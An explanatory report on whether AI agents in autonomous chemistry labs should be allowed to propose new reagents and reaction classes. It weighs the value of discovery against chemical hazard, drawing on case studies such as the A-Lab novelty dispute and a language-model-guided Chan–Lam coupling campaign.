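# Should AI Agents Choose New Reagents and Reactions? Discovery Value Against Chemical Hazard

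## What is a chemical search space, and how can an AI agent expand it?

An autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, combines robotic equipment with software that chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a loop. Chemists use these laboratories to improve reaction yields, look for catalysts and materials, or screen candidate drugs. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the field to two machines that he and his colleagues built: Adam, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with laboratory robots, and Eve, which searched for drugs. By his definition, a self-driving laboratory works "within a defined experimental domain".

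A chemical search space is the set of experiments that a system may choose from. In a closed search space, people have fixed the substances, the types of reaction and the range of settings in advance. In open-ended choice, an AI agent may propose a substance or a type of reaction that is on no prior list. These agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can search the literature, do calculations and send instructions to laboratory equipment. A model's training text covers far more chemistry than any one laboratory has the materials for, so the agent can suggest options that nobody thought to give it. Chemists disagree about how freely a laboratory should act on those suggestions. Untried substances and reactions may yield most of the discoveries, but a laboratory's existing safety reviews don't cover them.

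### The loop

Chemists often call this loop the design-make-test-analyse cycle. The software proposes an experiment, the equipment runs it, an instrument measures the result, and the software updates its estimate of what works before proposing another.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) shows the steps in practice. The University of Toronto team wanted to know which oxidant best turns p-toluidine, a simple organic compound, into a particular dye. A language-model agent proposed 28 small reactions using oxidants the laboratory already had: six oxidant systems in four amounts each, plus four controls. Chemists reviewed the design, and the reactions ran on a single plate at 0.2 millilitres each. The agent then sent samples to an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. The agent read each result, flagged wells where the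 sample transfer seemed to have failed, and picked the next well to measure. Potassium permanganate gave the strongest product signal. The best wells of the next three oxidants gave only about 7 to 8% as much, though each condition was run only once.

The updating step distinguishes this from working through a list. When Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored data and let the agent choose which wells to measure, it found the best one on about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

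In one stretch of almost eight and a half hours, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results without a message from any researcher. Its freedom was still narrow, because the reaction was a known one and an expert had approved the goal, the instrument method, the number of measurements and the list of wells before the campaign began. So a laboratory can be highly autonomous and still have a completely closed search space. An agent that may suggest any chemical in the world, with a person checking each suggestion, has little autonomy but a very open search space.

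Partway through the Toronto campaign, the researcher wanted more measurements than the approved limit allowed. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered directly in the campaign record without approval. The extra measurements added no new chemistry, but the boundaries of a closed search space are often database entries that people can change without a new review.

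### Counting experiments

The Suzuki coupling, one of the reactions that drug chemists use most, illustrates what a search space contains. It joins two carbon fragments. One starting material, an aryl halide, has a flat ring of carbon atoms carrying an atom such as bromine or iodine. The other, a boronic acid, carries a group containing boron. The reaction uses a palladium catalyst, a base and a solvent, and usually some heat.

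Here, a reagent is any substance that goes into the vessel, including the catalyst and the solvent. The conditions are settings such as temperature, time and concentration. A reaction class is a family of reactions that make the same kind of change by the same general method. If a chemist swaps bromobenzene for a different aryl bromide, the product changes but the reaction is still a Suzuki coupling. If she replaces the boronic acid with an alkyne (a molecule with a carbon-carbon triple bond), the reaction becomes a Sonogashira coupling, which belongs to a different class even though it also uses a palladium catalyst.

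Now suppose that a laboratory stocks 10 aryl halides, 10 boronic acids, 8 catalysts and 6 solvents, and permits 5 temperatures. The base, the time and the concentrations stay the same throughout. Each experiment takes one item from each column, so the number of possible experiments is

10 × 10 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 24,000.

A laboratory that tested a hundred combinations a day would need 240 days to test them all. Chemists therefore use an optimiser, a program that tries to find a good combination after testing a small fraction of the total. The usual method is Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts the outcome of each untried combination and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then suggests experiments whose predicted outcomes are good, or uncertain enough to be worth checking.

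Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) describes software of this kind. Users first define the plausible experiments by listing catalysts, reagents, ligands (molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and tune it), solvents and other options. The program picks a first batch of experiments, the chemist enters the results, and the program suggests another batch, narrowing the choices until the yield stops improving. It can only suggest options from the list. If the best solvent isn't listed, the program will still report a best result, and its output won't show that a better solvent was left out.

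A language-model agent has no such table unless people give it one. Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes (2023), in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, connected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to web search, a code interpreter and the documentation for laboratory robots. On paper, their agent could plan almost any synthesis. Given a two-word request to make ibuprofen, it found a route online and correctly identified the first step. In the physical test, however, it could use only what was on a plate the researchers supplied, which held several aryl halides, the coupling partners for Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent. The agent looked up the reactions, chose suitable ingredients and wrote the robot's instructions, and analysis found both products. Its choice of halide varied between runs, sometimes favoring the more reactive option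 and sometimes the less toxic one.

So whether a search space is closed depends far more on the laboratory's rules than on the type of software. Researchers can restrict a language model to a fixed table as strictly as they can any optimiser. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) did this with five leading models on seven existing datasets, and compared their performance with that of published statistical methods. One version of the test replaced every chemical name with an uninformative code, so the models had to rely on the results alone rather than on chemical knowledge.

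*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) suggests that a language model may help within a fixed table when the choices are complex categories, when there is little literature, or when the constraints are given in ordinary language and keep changing. Conventional methods may still be better when a few well-chosen variables describe the problem and reliable estimates of uncertainty matter most.

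### Three kinds of expansion

A laboratory can expand its search space in three ways. It can widen the range of conditions, for instance by permitting a higher temperature. It can add a new reagent, such as another solvent, within a known reaction class. It can also add a new reaction class. Each affects the size of the space differently.

| Change to the Suzuki table | Kind of expansion | Experiments added |
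|---|---|---|
| A sixth temperature, above the current maximum | Wider range of conditions | 4,800 |
| A seventh solvent | New reagent | 4,000 |
| A ninth catalyst | New reagent | 3,000 |
| An eleventh aryl halide | New reagent | 2,400 |
| An optional additive, where there was none before | New reagent | 24,000 |
| The Sonogashira coupling | New reaction class | A separate table |

The new solvent adds 4,000 experiments (10 × 10 × 8 × 5) because it can be used with every combination of the other columns. The additive creates a new column, so each of the original 24,000 experiments can now be run with or without it, which adds another 24,000. A new reaction class needs a separate table because it has its own starting materials and probably its own catalysts and temperatures.

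These figures measure the size of the search space, which is a poor guide to how unfamiliar or dangerous the additions are. Adding a sixth temperature creates more experiments than adding a seventh solvent, but it introduces no unfamiliar substance.

When an agent's choice is open-ended, there is no fixed table of options to count. The American Chemical Society's student textbook *Safety in Academic Chemistry Laboratories* put the number of substances in the main chemical registry at more than 126 million, and that figure is now old. If any of them could fill the solvent column, the Suzuki table would have around 500 billion entries. Nearly all of those would be absurd, so the agent's usefulness depends on how well it can pick out the few sensible ones.

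A laboratory can be open to one kind of expansion and closed to the others, so calling it "open" or "closed" is unclear unless the kind is specified. The Toronto campaign was closed to all three. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign on the Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that links carbon to nitrogen. People chose the reaction classes and the language model proposed the additive, so that campaign was open to new reagents but closed to new reaction classes.

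Hardware also limits the search space, often without anyone having decided on the limits. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, point out that AI agents can increasingly propose new experiments, while existing autonomous laboratories can run only the procedures their builders had in mind. An agent might suggest an excellent new reaction class that the robot can't carry out. Bai and colleagues are trying to remove that obstacle with a laboratory that designs and configures its own setup from a high-level goal, and they have tested it on the synthesis of quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. If such systems become common, the equipment will no longer keep the search space small by default, and operators would have to set the limits on purpose.

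### Hazard, risk and the two positions

Safety specialists distinguish hazard from risk. The American Chemical Society's textbook defines a hazard as a potential source of danger or harm, and risk as a combination of how likely an unwanted incident is, how severe it would be, and how often people are exposed. Its example is the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when water leaked into a tank of methyl isocyanate at an Indian pesticide plant and the violent reaction released a toxic cloud that killed thousands. The hazard was the chemical's tendency to react with water, which was always present. Because some of the safety features were out of action, the risk was higher than necessary. HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, guidance from the Irish workplace safety regulator, notes that a barrier keeping people out of a dangerous area lowers the risk but does not remove the hazard.

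Expanding an autonomous laboratory's search space can introduce a new hazard, but enclosures, small quantities and the absence of people nearby can lower the resulting risk. Whether they lower it enough depends on what is added.

Closed search spaces also appeal to safety reviewers, partly because they can contain few substances. The Suzuki table has 24,000 experiments but only 35 substances, counting the base. A competent chemist can look up all 35, consider how they might react with one another at the highest temperature, and approve the whole table at once. The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* gives techniques for routine protocols, modifications to current research and entirely new activities, and stresses that researchers need to recognise and respond to change. By that division, running another row of an approved table is routine,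 a hotter temperature or an extra solvent is a modification, and a new reaction class is probably an entirely new activity.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), by researchers at several Chinese institutes, gives a more formal version of the same idea. It borrows a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system can operate safely. It describes the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers, x, including temperatures, pressures and stocks of materials. Each safety requirement is a function c, and the laboratory is inside its domain as long as c(x) ≤ 0 for every function. If the maximum temperature is 100 °C, for instance, one function is the temperature minus 100. Raising the maximum requires a good reason, but only one number changes. Adding a reagent is harder, because somebody has to find out what the substance must not come into contact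 with before writing that as a function.

People who favour more open choice argue that a search within a fixed list of catalysts and solvents can find the best combination of what its compilers thought plausible, but never a substance they overlooked. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls today's best systems "fenced-in explorers" and thinks it unlikely that they can make the new molecules society needs, although he is concerned as much with what the machines can physically do as with what the rules permit. Henson, Gromski and Cronin (2018), in *Designing Algorithms To Aid Discovery by Chemical Robots*, argued that robots built for discovery have to cope with the unknown, and admitted that this is a profoundly hard problem. On this view, caution can delay or prevent new medicines and catalysts. Human chemists also regularly try unfamiliar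 reagents under ordinary precautions, so a rule that an agent may never suggest one would be stricter than the rule for people.

People who put hazard first reply that a trained chemist working with an unfamiliar reagent is there to spot the early signs of a reaction running out of control, whereas a robot responds only to what its sensors and software cover. *Safe-SDL* warns that a language model can write a procedure that is correct in form but dangerous in practice, with the wrong conditions, steps in the wrong order, or outdated safety advice. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a preprint, says that safety has to come to the forefront as these laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes. A new reagent is also least understood when the agent first proposes it, and an automated system could repeat a mistake across a whole plate before anyone looked. Supporters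 of this position could still accept new reagents once a named, competent person has signed off, or through staged expansion, which enlarges the search space in steps that each need evidence from the one before.

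## How much can be discovered inside a closed search space, and what does it miss?

The Suzuki table in the previous section covered 24,000 experiments using only 35 substances. Companies that sell molecules to drug researchers also combine a limited set of substances, on a far larger scale, and their catalogues are good evidence that a closed search space can still contain much that is new.

### Billions of molecules from a few reactions

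A make-on-demand library is a catalogue of molecules, most of which nobody has made yet. The supplier lists the starting materials it can get, called building blocks, and the reactions it can run reliably. A computer then works out every product those reactions could give. Researchers search the catalogue for promising structures, and the supplier makes only the ones they order.

Enamine, a Ukrainian chemical supplier, offers one of the largest of these libraries, REAL Space. The October 2026 release contains 113.7 billion compounds, up from about 650 million in early 2018, according to *REAL Space*, a page by BioSolveIT, the software company that launched the library with Enamine. All of them come from 161 reactions and 211,806 building blocks. The page lists a delivery time of three to four weeks and a success rate above 80%, though these are a seller's figures. Enamine's larger library,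 xREAL Space, contains trillions of compounds, according to Chemspace (2026), a company that sells access to it.

The numbers get so large because each building block of one type can combine with every block of another. If a reaction joins an acid to an amine and the supplier has 50,000 of each, there are 2.5 billion possible products. Adding 5,000 of each increases the supplier's stock by 10% but the number of products by 21%. The number of products grows even faster for reactions that join three building blocks.

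BioSolveIT's *Enamine's REAL Space September 2025 Update* (2025) and the two releases that BioSolveIT announced after it show how the library has grown recently:

| Release of REAL Space | Compounds | Reactions | Building blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 83 billion | 172 | 192,487 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 94.5 billion | 173 | 202,620 |
| October 2026 | 113.7 billion | 161 | 211,806 |

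In about a year, the number of compounds rose by 37% and the number of building blocks by 10%, while the number of reactions fell. The number of reactions may have fallen only because BioSolveIT now groups them differently, since it also counts 910 "technical reactions" in the latest release. Either way, new reaction classes don't appear to have driven the growth.

A newer library uses even fewer reactions. In *onepot CORE*, Tyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe 3.4 billion molecules that their company, Onepot AI, can make with seven reactions that medicinal chemists commonly use. Commercial partners have tested three of the reactions, including the Suzuki coupling, and the other four are in beta testing. A language-model agent called Phil developed the procedures through its own experiments on the company's equipment. Phil had a lot of freedom over conditions but worked within the seven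 reaction classes.

Onepot AI's reagent list is much less fixed. The company doesn't keep a large stock of building blocks. It combines the catalogues of several US suppliers and removes molecules that are highly reactive, very heavy or isotopically labelled. Any new product in a supplier's catalogue that passes this filter can become a reagent in the search space, and nobody has to approve it individually.

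Adding a reaction class takes more work than adding building blocks. Chemists usually have to write filters by hand for each new reaction to exclude starting materials that will make it fail. Tyrin and colleagues replaced these filters with a machine-learning model trained partly on their own experiments. For amide coupling, the most common reaction in their library, the in-house data raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 77% on a test with equal numbers of successes and failures, where guessing would have scored 50%. The model still misclassifies roughly one in four of these test reactions, which helps explain why companies add building blocks more readily than reactions.

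Tyrin and colleagues also checked that the platform makes the intended compounds. They confirmed the structures of 24 compounds and made a series of molecules based on three known diabetes drugs. A known inhibitor they made was about as potent as the commercial version. These are good tests of quality, but they don't show that the library contains a new medicine.

The libraries therefore support expanding the search space in one way, by adding reagents. They also show that a laboratory can discover a lot with a fixed list of reaction classes, at least if it is looking for molecules that resemble existing drugs.

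### Better conditions for known reactions

Closed spaces also suit optimisation. In 2022, Nicholas Angello and colleagues published a closed-loop search for general conditions for the Suzuki coupling of heteroaryl compounds, which are common in drugs and have rings containing atoms such as nitrogen. General conditions are a single recipe that works for many pairs of starting materials, which is harder to find than the best recipe for one pair. The robot and its optimiser found conditions that gave twice the average yield of a widely used benchmark.

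In Yale Scientific's *Robots vs humans organic chemistry edition* (2023), Bartosz Grzybowski, one of the chemists on that project, credits the algorithm's success partly to its learning from failed reactions as well as successful ones. He also defends short lists of reactions in principle. Chemistry has fifty to a hundred thousand reaction types, he says, and "it all might be unnecessary, in some sense", because nature builds its molecules by repeating very few operations. This is his opinion, and nobody has shown that a handful of reactions can make every molecule chemists need.

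A search can find much higher yields without introducing any new chemicals. In *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning*, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2018) had a neural network choose among 5,760 Suzuki couplings that another group had already run. They trained it on a random tenth of the reactions, 576 in all, whose yields averaged 39%. The network then chose 100 more, whose yields averaged 85%.

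Later work uses much more data. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* (2026) recommends conditions based on 66,000 high-throughput experiments, which are very small reactions run in parallel. Many of these reactions reached the high-throughput laboratory only after a chemist's first attempt had failed, so the data are more informative about difficult reactions than easy ones.

None of these results is evidence for expansion. People decided what could go into the vessel, and the software found a better combination.

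### New reactions from 18 chemicals

For their main experiment, Granda and colleagues, led by Leroy Cronin at the University of Glasgow, wanted a robot that would look for new reactions instead of improving known ones. *An autonomous organic reaction search engine for chemical reactivity* (Dragone, Sans and colleagues, 2017) described an earlier version that had searched 64 possible combinations. The 2018 robot had a fixed pool of 18 chemicals and could mix any two or three of them, which gave it 969 possible experiments (153 pairs and 816 triples).

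The robot prepared each mixture in the same solvent, left it for two hours, and then recorded two kinds of spectrum, which depend on the molecules present. It had already recorded the spectra of the 18 chemicals separately, so it could compare the sum of the ingredients' spectra with the spectrum of the mixture. A clear difference meant that something had reacted. The software learned to make this judgement from 72 mixtures labelled by an expert chemist, and it agreed with the chemist about 86% of the time.

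The software knew nothing about the structures of the chemicals. It described each mixture as a row of 18 ones and zeros, with a one for each ingredient present. After 90 random experiments, it used linear discriminant analysis to estimate how likely each remaining mixture was to react. In simple terms, the method gives every ingredient a weight and adds up the weights of those in the mixture:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₁₈ + b

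Here x is one if the ingredient is present and zero if it isn't, w is its weight, and b is a constant. The robot ran the mixture with the highest score, added the result to its database, recalculated the weights and chose again.

Granda and colleagues ran 100 simulated searches through data that the robot had collected. Given the results for slightly more than 10% of the mixtures, the software could predict with over 80% accuracy whether the others would react. Its formula can learn that an ingredient tends to react with most things, but it has no term for pairs, so it can't learn that two ingredients that don't react in other mixtures will react with each other. Chemists would also be least likely to expect those combinations.

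The robot only identified mixtures that seemed to react. Chemists then examined the spectra, repeated promising reactions by hand, isolated the products and worked out their structures. They reported four new reactions, with yields between 18% and 28%. One product belonged to a previously unreported class of nitrones (compounds with a particular nitrogen and oxygen group). Another reaction worked with related starting materials and gave six more compounds.

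Granda and colleagues fixed the reagents and the conditions but left the reaction class open. Their result is therefore evidence for allowing new reaction classes. It is also evidence that new chemistry is possible without unfamiliar reagents.

People chose the 18 chemicals because they were reactive and had different structures, which means much of the potential for discovery was in the pool before the robot started. The result also weakens one of the main safety arguments for closed spaces, because a reviewer could have looked up all 18 substances in an afternoon but would not have found the four new reactions in any reference book. The software's rule was to run the mixture most likely to react, which adds to the concern for a laboratory worried about unexpected reactions.

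### What happens when the boundary is wrong

An experiment can test the complaint that people leave good options out of a closed search space. In *SPACESHIP*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that finds for itself the conditions under which a synthesis succeeds. They used two well-known ways of making gold nanomaterials. One reduces a gold salt with citrate to make small particles, and the other grows gold rods from tiny seed particles.

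Kim and colleagues started with every condition that the equipment could physically run, rather than a range taken from the literature or from experience. For the particles, the software could vary the concentrations of gold salt and citrate and the reaction time. After each experiment, it used the result, whether particles had formed or not, to update its map of where the synthesis works, then selected the condition whose result would be most informative. It had two statistical models, one better with little data and one better with more, and used whichever was performing better at the time.

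For comparison, the team also ran a full grid of 512 experiments, with eight values of each variable. The abstract reports that the software reached 90% accuracy with 23 experiments. Kim and colleagues measured that accuracy against a smooth map calculated from the 512 runs. To decide which of its two models was doing better, the software also checked both against 50 conditions whose outcomes came from the same map. A laboratory without the map would have to run those 50 as well, for a total of 73 experiments, which is still about a seventh of the full grid.

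The more important finding for this report is that particles form in a region about eight times as large as the one published recipes suggest. For the rods, where the software varied the volumes of four solutions, the region was four times as large. Papers tend to report successes from a few conditions and leave out failures, so a map built from them covers only the conditions that somebody tried.

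Some of the difference probably comes from the definition of success. The software counted a particle synthesis as successful if the product's light absorption had a clear enough peak. Researchers who publish a recipe usually want particles of a particular size and quality, and won't report every condition that gives any particles. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as success depends on the researcher's goal.

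Published boundaries were also too wide in places. Some conditions reported to produce gold rods produced none on the team's equipment. When the team switched to a hot plate that stirred continuously and controlled temperature differently, the accuracy of its own model fell from about 90% to about 70%, and restoring it took 14 more experiments. If a boundary can move this much between two hot plates in one laboratory, copying one from another group's paper is questionable for safety as well as for discovery.

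SPACESHIP widened the range of conditions but kept the reagents for each synthesis the same. The reaction classes were familiar, and the equipment still set the outer limits. Within those limits, the team also found a two-stage pattern in the growth of the rods that it says nobody had reported. Kim and colleagues expect their system to adapt quickly to new reagents, but they didn't test this. Their chemistry was also forgiving, because a failed condition leaves a vial without detectable gold particles. The software can therefore find where a synthesis stops working by testing conditions past that point.

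### Why the reagent list is narrower than it needs to be

Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence on reagents in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*. "Anthropogenic" means caused by people. They studied metal oxides that chemists grow in hot water with the help of amines, a large family of nitrogen compounds, and found that 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the reported compounds.

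To test whether the popular amines worked better, the team ran 548 experiments with randomly generated choices. The popularity of an amine or of the reaction conditions had no relation to whether the reaction succeeded. Chemists had apparently been copying one another's choices or repeating their own, rather than using good judgement.

The habit also affected machine learning. A model trained on a small set of random experiments made better predictions than one trained on a larger set of experiments that people had chosen. Alexander Norquist, one of the researchers, told Chemistry World that the first model helped them discover compounds the other would have missed completely.

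Of the results in this section, this one most directly supports adding reagents, and it also supports using wider conditions. However, it comes from one kind of inorganic synthesis, and the unpopular reagents were all amines. The experiments tested whether chemists should use more of the options within a familiar family of substances, but not whether they should try a completely different kind of reagent or a new reaction class.

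A language-model agent learns chemistry mostly from what people have written, so it has probably absorbed many of the same preferences. Even with permission to suggest any reagent, it might keep suggesting popular ones. Picking at random from a long list of approved amines could therefore lead to less common reagents than letting a language model choose freely.

Chemists also have ordinary reasons to keep reagent lists narrow. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes the preference for familiar conditions and easily bought reagents as a rational strategy, because a chemist who needs a product wants the reaction to work. In the study of 66,000 high-throughput experiments, chemists sometimes leave a superior reagent off the plate because it is too expensive, hard to get in larger amounts, or awkward to remove afterwards. A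 newly added reagent also starts with no data, so people have to include it deliberately before the software can recommend it.

Cost and convenience are poor reasons to exclude a reagent from a search for new chemistry, since a reagent too expensive for a factory might still lead to a useful discovery in a small vial. They also have little to do with hazard. A laboratory could add many substances that chemists already know how to handle, and it might gain a good part of the benefit that supporters of open choice expect.

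### Does chemistry need more reaction classes?

In 2016, Dean Brown and Jonas Boström compared the reactions that medicinal chemists used in 2014 with those used three decades earlier. None of the most frequent reactions in 2014, which included amide formation and the Suzuki coupling, had been discovered in the previous 20 years. They also showed that relying on these reactions fills collections of molecules with certain shapes and leaves other shapes rare.

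Chemists have discovered many medicines with a short list of reactions. This may mean that the list is good enough, or that chemists have kept finding the kinds of medicine it can make. The overcrowded shapes favour the second reading, but they don't show that the rare shapes would have made better drugs. The seven reactions in Onepot AI's 2026 library also include amide formation and the Suzuki coupling.

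Rana, Pflüger and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing Substrate Selection*, estimate that more than 10,000 new reaction protocols appear each year but only a handful move from universities into practical use. They blame this largely on poor knowledge of a reaction's scope, meaning which starting materials it works with. Chemists who publish a new reaction test it on a selection of starting materials that is often biased.

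This weakens the case for letting an agent add reaction classes freely. If thousands of published reactions go unused because nobody knows their scope, an agent that proposes another one hasn't solved the main problem. An autonomous laboratory could help more by testing a published reaction on many starting materials. That would still add a reaction class to the laboratory's search space, but a reviewer could read about it beforehand.

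Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, takes a more ambitious view. He thinks the molecules beyond the reach of today's "fenced-in explorers" include medicines for untreated diseases, catalysts for recycling plastic, and stabilisers for longer-lasting batteries. Few of these resemble the drug-like molecules that fill make-on-demand libraries, so the enormous size of those libraries doesn't really answer his point.

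Coley bases his argument largely on his experience building such systems. As a graduate student, he worked on a platform that made drug molecules using AI-planned reactions. It worked, he writes, but "only within narrow boundaries". The plan looked simple on a whiteboard but was much harder to carry out at the bench, because AI-generated recipes leave out details that a robot needs. He also notes that many molecules, including complicated ones from nature, take months or years to make.

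The obstacles he lists are mostly practical: sticky powders, thick liquids, sensitive intermediates, and results that are hard to interpret. He wants better synthesis planning, better sensors and data analysis, and software that can recover when an instrument fails. His essay supports new reaction classes as a long-term goal, but it doesn't show that safety rules are what currently prevents the discoveries. He also doesn't estimate how many of the needed molecules lie outside today's systems, and it's hard to see how anybody could.

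The stronger test would be for an agent to propose a reagent that people had left out, and for that reagent to work. The Chan–Lam campaign, in which a language model proposed the additive, is an example.

### What counts as a discovery?

Each of these arguments depends on counting discoveries, but what counts as a discovery varies widely between experiments. A make-on-demand library can contain billions of new molecules that nobody has any use for. An optimiser can double a yield without finding anything new. A dispute over the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how much the number of discoveries can depend on the definition.

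The A-Lab makes inorganic powders. Its robots mix solid starting materials, called precursors, heat them in a furnace and measure the product with X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software interprets the pattern, and if the product isn't mostly the intended compound, the laboratory tries another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so.

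Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each of the A-Lab's products, plus two that its team had obtained with human help, for a total of 43. They found that the software had misidentified most of them and that the rest were already known, and concluded that none was new.

The most common problem involved disorder. When sodium chloride and potassium chloride form a mixed crystal, the sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same positions, and chemists call the material disordered. The database that the A-Lab used can't represent a position shared by two elements, so its predicted compounds have each element in its own place. Such a compound can look new when chemists already know the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes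 were probably known disordered materials.

X-ray diffraction can often tell an ordered compound from a disordered one, because order usually adds peaks to the pattern or changes their heights. But if the elements scatter X-rays in a similar way, the patterns may be nearly identical. Leeman and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have to show that a pattern fits the new compound and also rule out the known materials that the same ingredients could have formed, as well as leftover starting material. A fast laboratory that checks only for its target compound will tend to report that it made that compound, even when it made a known material instead.

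In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) accepted part of the criticism. They now say that the materials were new to the platform that predicted them, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes out of 57. After re-examining the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and called the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this second analysis. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials".

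The two groups still count different things. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard, the A-Lab succeeded with 36 of its targets (63%) in 17 days, which is a useful measure of how well it can follow a prediction. Leeman and colleagues asked whether it had made anything that nobody had made before, and concluded that it had not. The two groups also still disagree about some of the identifications.

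In a November 2025 talk, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, Juelsholt (2025) warned that computational tools still often mistake known disordered materials for new ordered ones. As an example, he used a compound that Microsoft's MatterGen software had proposed. It came out disordered when researchers made it.

Human chemists misidentify products as well. A year after the Glasgow paper, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2019) reported in *Author Correction* that they had got the structure of one of their four products wrong. The robot had noticed a reaction, and people made the error afterwards. The Glasgow paper's evidence of novelty is also indirect. Granda and colleagues scored how much the starting materials resemble the product, both in their own reactions and in 3.5 million known ones, and all four of theirs were among the 10% with the lowest resemblance. This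 shows that the molecules change a great deal during the reaction, but finding out whether anyone had seen the reaction before requires a literature search.

These disputes make the benefits of expansion harder to measure than its advocates sometimes suggest. If an agent adds an unusual reagent and the instrument shows an unexpected signal, someone still has to isolate and identify the product. Each expansion adds to that work by increasing the number of possible products to rule out.

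The A-Lab's failures give specific evidence about the boundaries of its search space. The A-Lab failed to obtain 17 targets. For eleven of them, the reactions were too slow, and the software couldn't respond by regrinding the powder or heating it for longer. When the researchers reground the samples themselves and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two of the targets. This is direct evidence for widening the range of conditions, although the researchers made that change, not the software.

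The evidence on reagents is weaker. The A-Lab used only precursors that were stable in air and contained two elements. Szymanski and colleagues say that this sometimes forced it into routes that got stuck at a very stable intermediate, and that more reactive precursors might have avoided the problem, but they didn't try any. Because the A-Lab handles its samples in open air, they also excluded from the start every target that they expected to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. These limits made the laboratory simpler to run and probably safer, but nobody knows whether the excluded materials would have been valuable enough to justify the extra difficulty.

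## What happened when language models chose the chemistry?

In 2026, the chemistry company Molecule.one ran two campaigns in which a language model proposed the chemistry instead of picking from a table. Both took place in Maria Lab, the company's high-throughput laboratory, where a set of chemistry models called Maria AI turns research plans into instructions for robots. The first ran from March to June and used ideas from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the Chan–Lam coupling. The second ran in October and used ideas from Google's Gemini 4 Argon for a reaction that removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule.

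The Chan–Lam campaign did not allow new reaction classes. In the nitrogen campaign, people asked for a new reagent that would make new chemistry possible, so the reaction class was open too.

### The Chan–Lam coupling and TEMPO

The Chan–Lam coupling uses a copper catalyst to join a boronic acid, one of the two starting materials in a Suzuki coupling, to a molecule with a hydrogen atom on nitrogen. Many medicines contain the carbon-nitrogen bond it forms. The reaction works under mild conditions in open air.

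After a copper atom has joined one pair of fragments, it holds one extra electron, which prevents it from starting again. An oxidant, a substance that takes electrons, has to remove it, and chemists usually use oxygen from the air. Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, the preprint on the campaign, explain that this is a weak point because the oxygen may also form peroxides, which attack the boronic acid and replace its boron with oxygen. That produces a phenol, which can use up still more boronic acid. Chemists often compensate by adding 1.5 to 3 times as much boronic acid as the reaction should need.

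The campaign focused on primary sulfonamides, a family of nitrogen compounds found in cancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics. Because their nitrogen is unusually unreactive, much of the boronic acid breaks down before it can couple.

TEMPO is a mild oxidant and a radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron. Most radicals react almost immediately, but TEMPO is stable enough to store. Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the reaction is named after, tried it with his colleagues in their early work. It only occasionally did better than oxygen, but they tested few examples of each kind of compound. Air became the standard choice, and Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO to develop a method.

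### How the model arrived at TEMPO

OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* (2026) describes prompts in which chemists asked whether a particular strategy could improve a particular reaction class. Molecule.one's website, *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*, says that GPT-5.4 and Maria "picked the research area", but people had already picked the Chan–Lam coupling, and the model picked only primary sulfonamides.

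In three phases, the model generated thousands of proposals and ranked them by criteria such as novelty and how practical the experiments would be. After each phase, chemists read a short list of the top proposals, kept a few, and suggested refinements.

The model began the first phase by looking for a greener solvent. It dropped sulfonamides because their products might be hard to identify, then returned to them because so little earlier work existed. By the end of the phase, it planned to add boric acid and a fluoride salt and to keep air as the oxidant. The chemists then told it to keep the same starting materials and explore different conditions. The model turned to other oxidants, copper salts, bases and ligands only after that instruction, so the chemists deserve some of the credit for TEMPO.

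Even then, the model gave TEMPO a minor role, describing it in its notes as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". TEMPO captures other radicals, so chemists can add it to a reaction to test whether radicals are involved. If the reaction slows, they probably are. The notes also cite an older use of TEMPO in the Chan–Lam coupling, so the model had come across the precedent.

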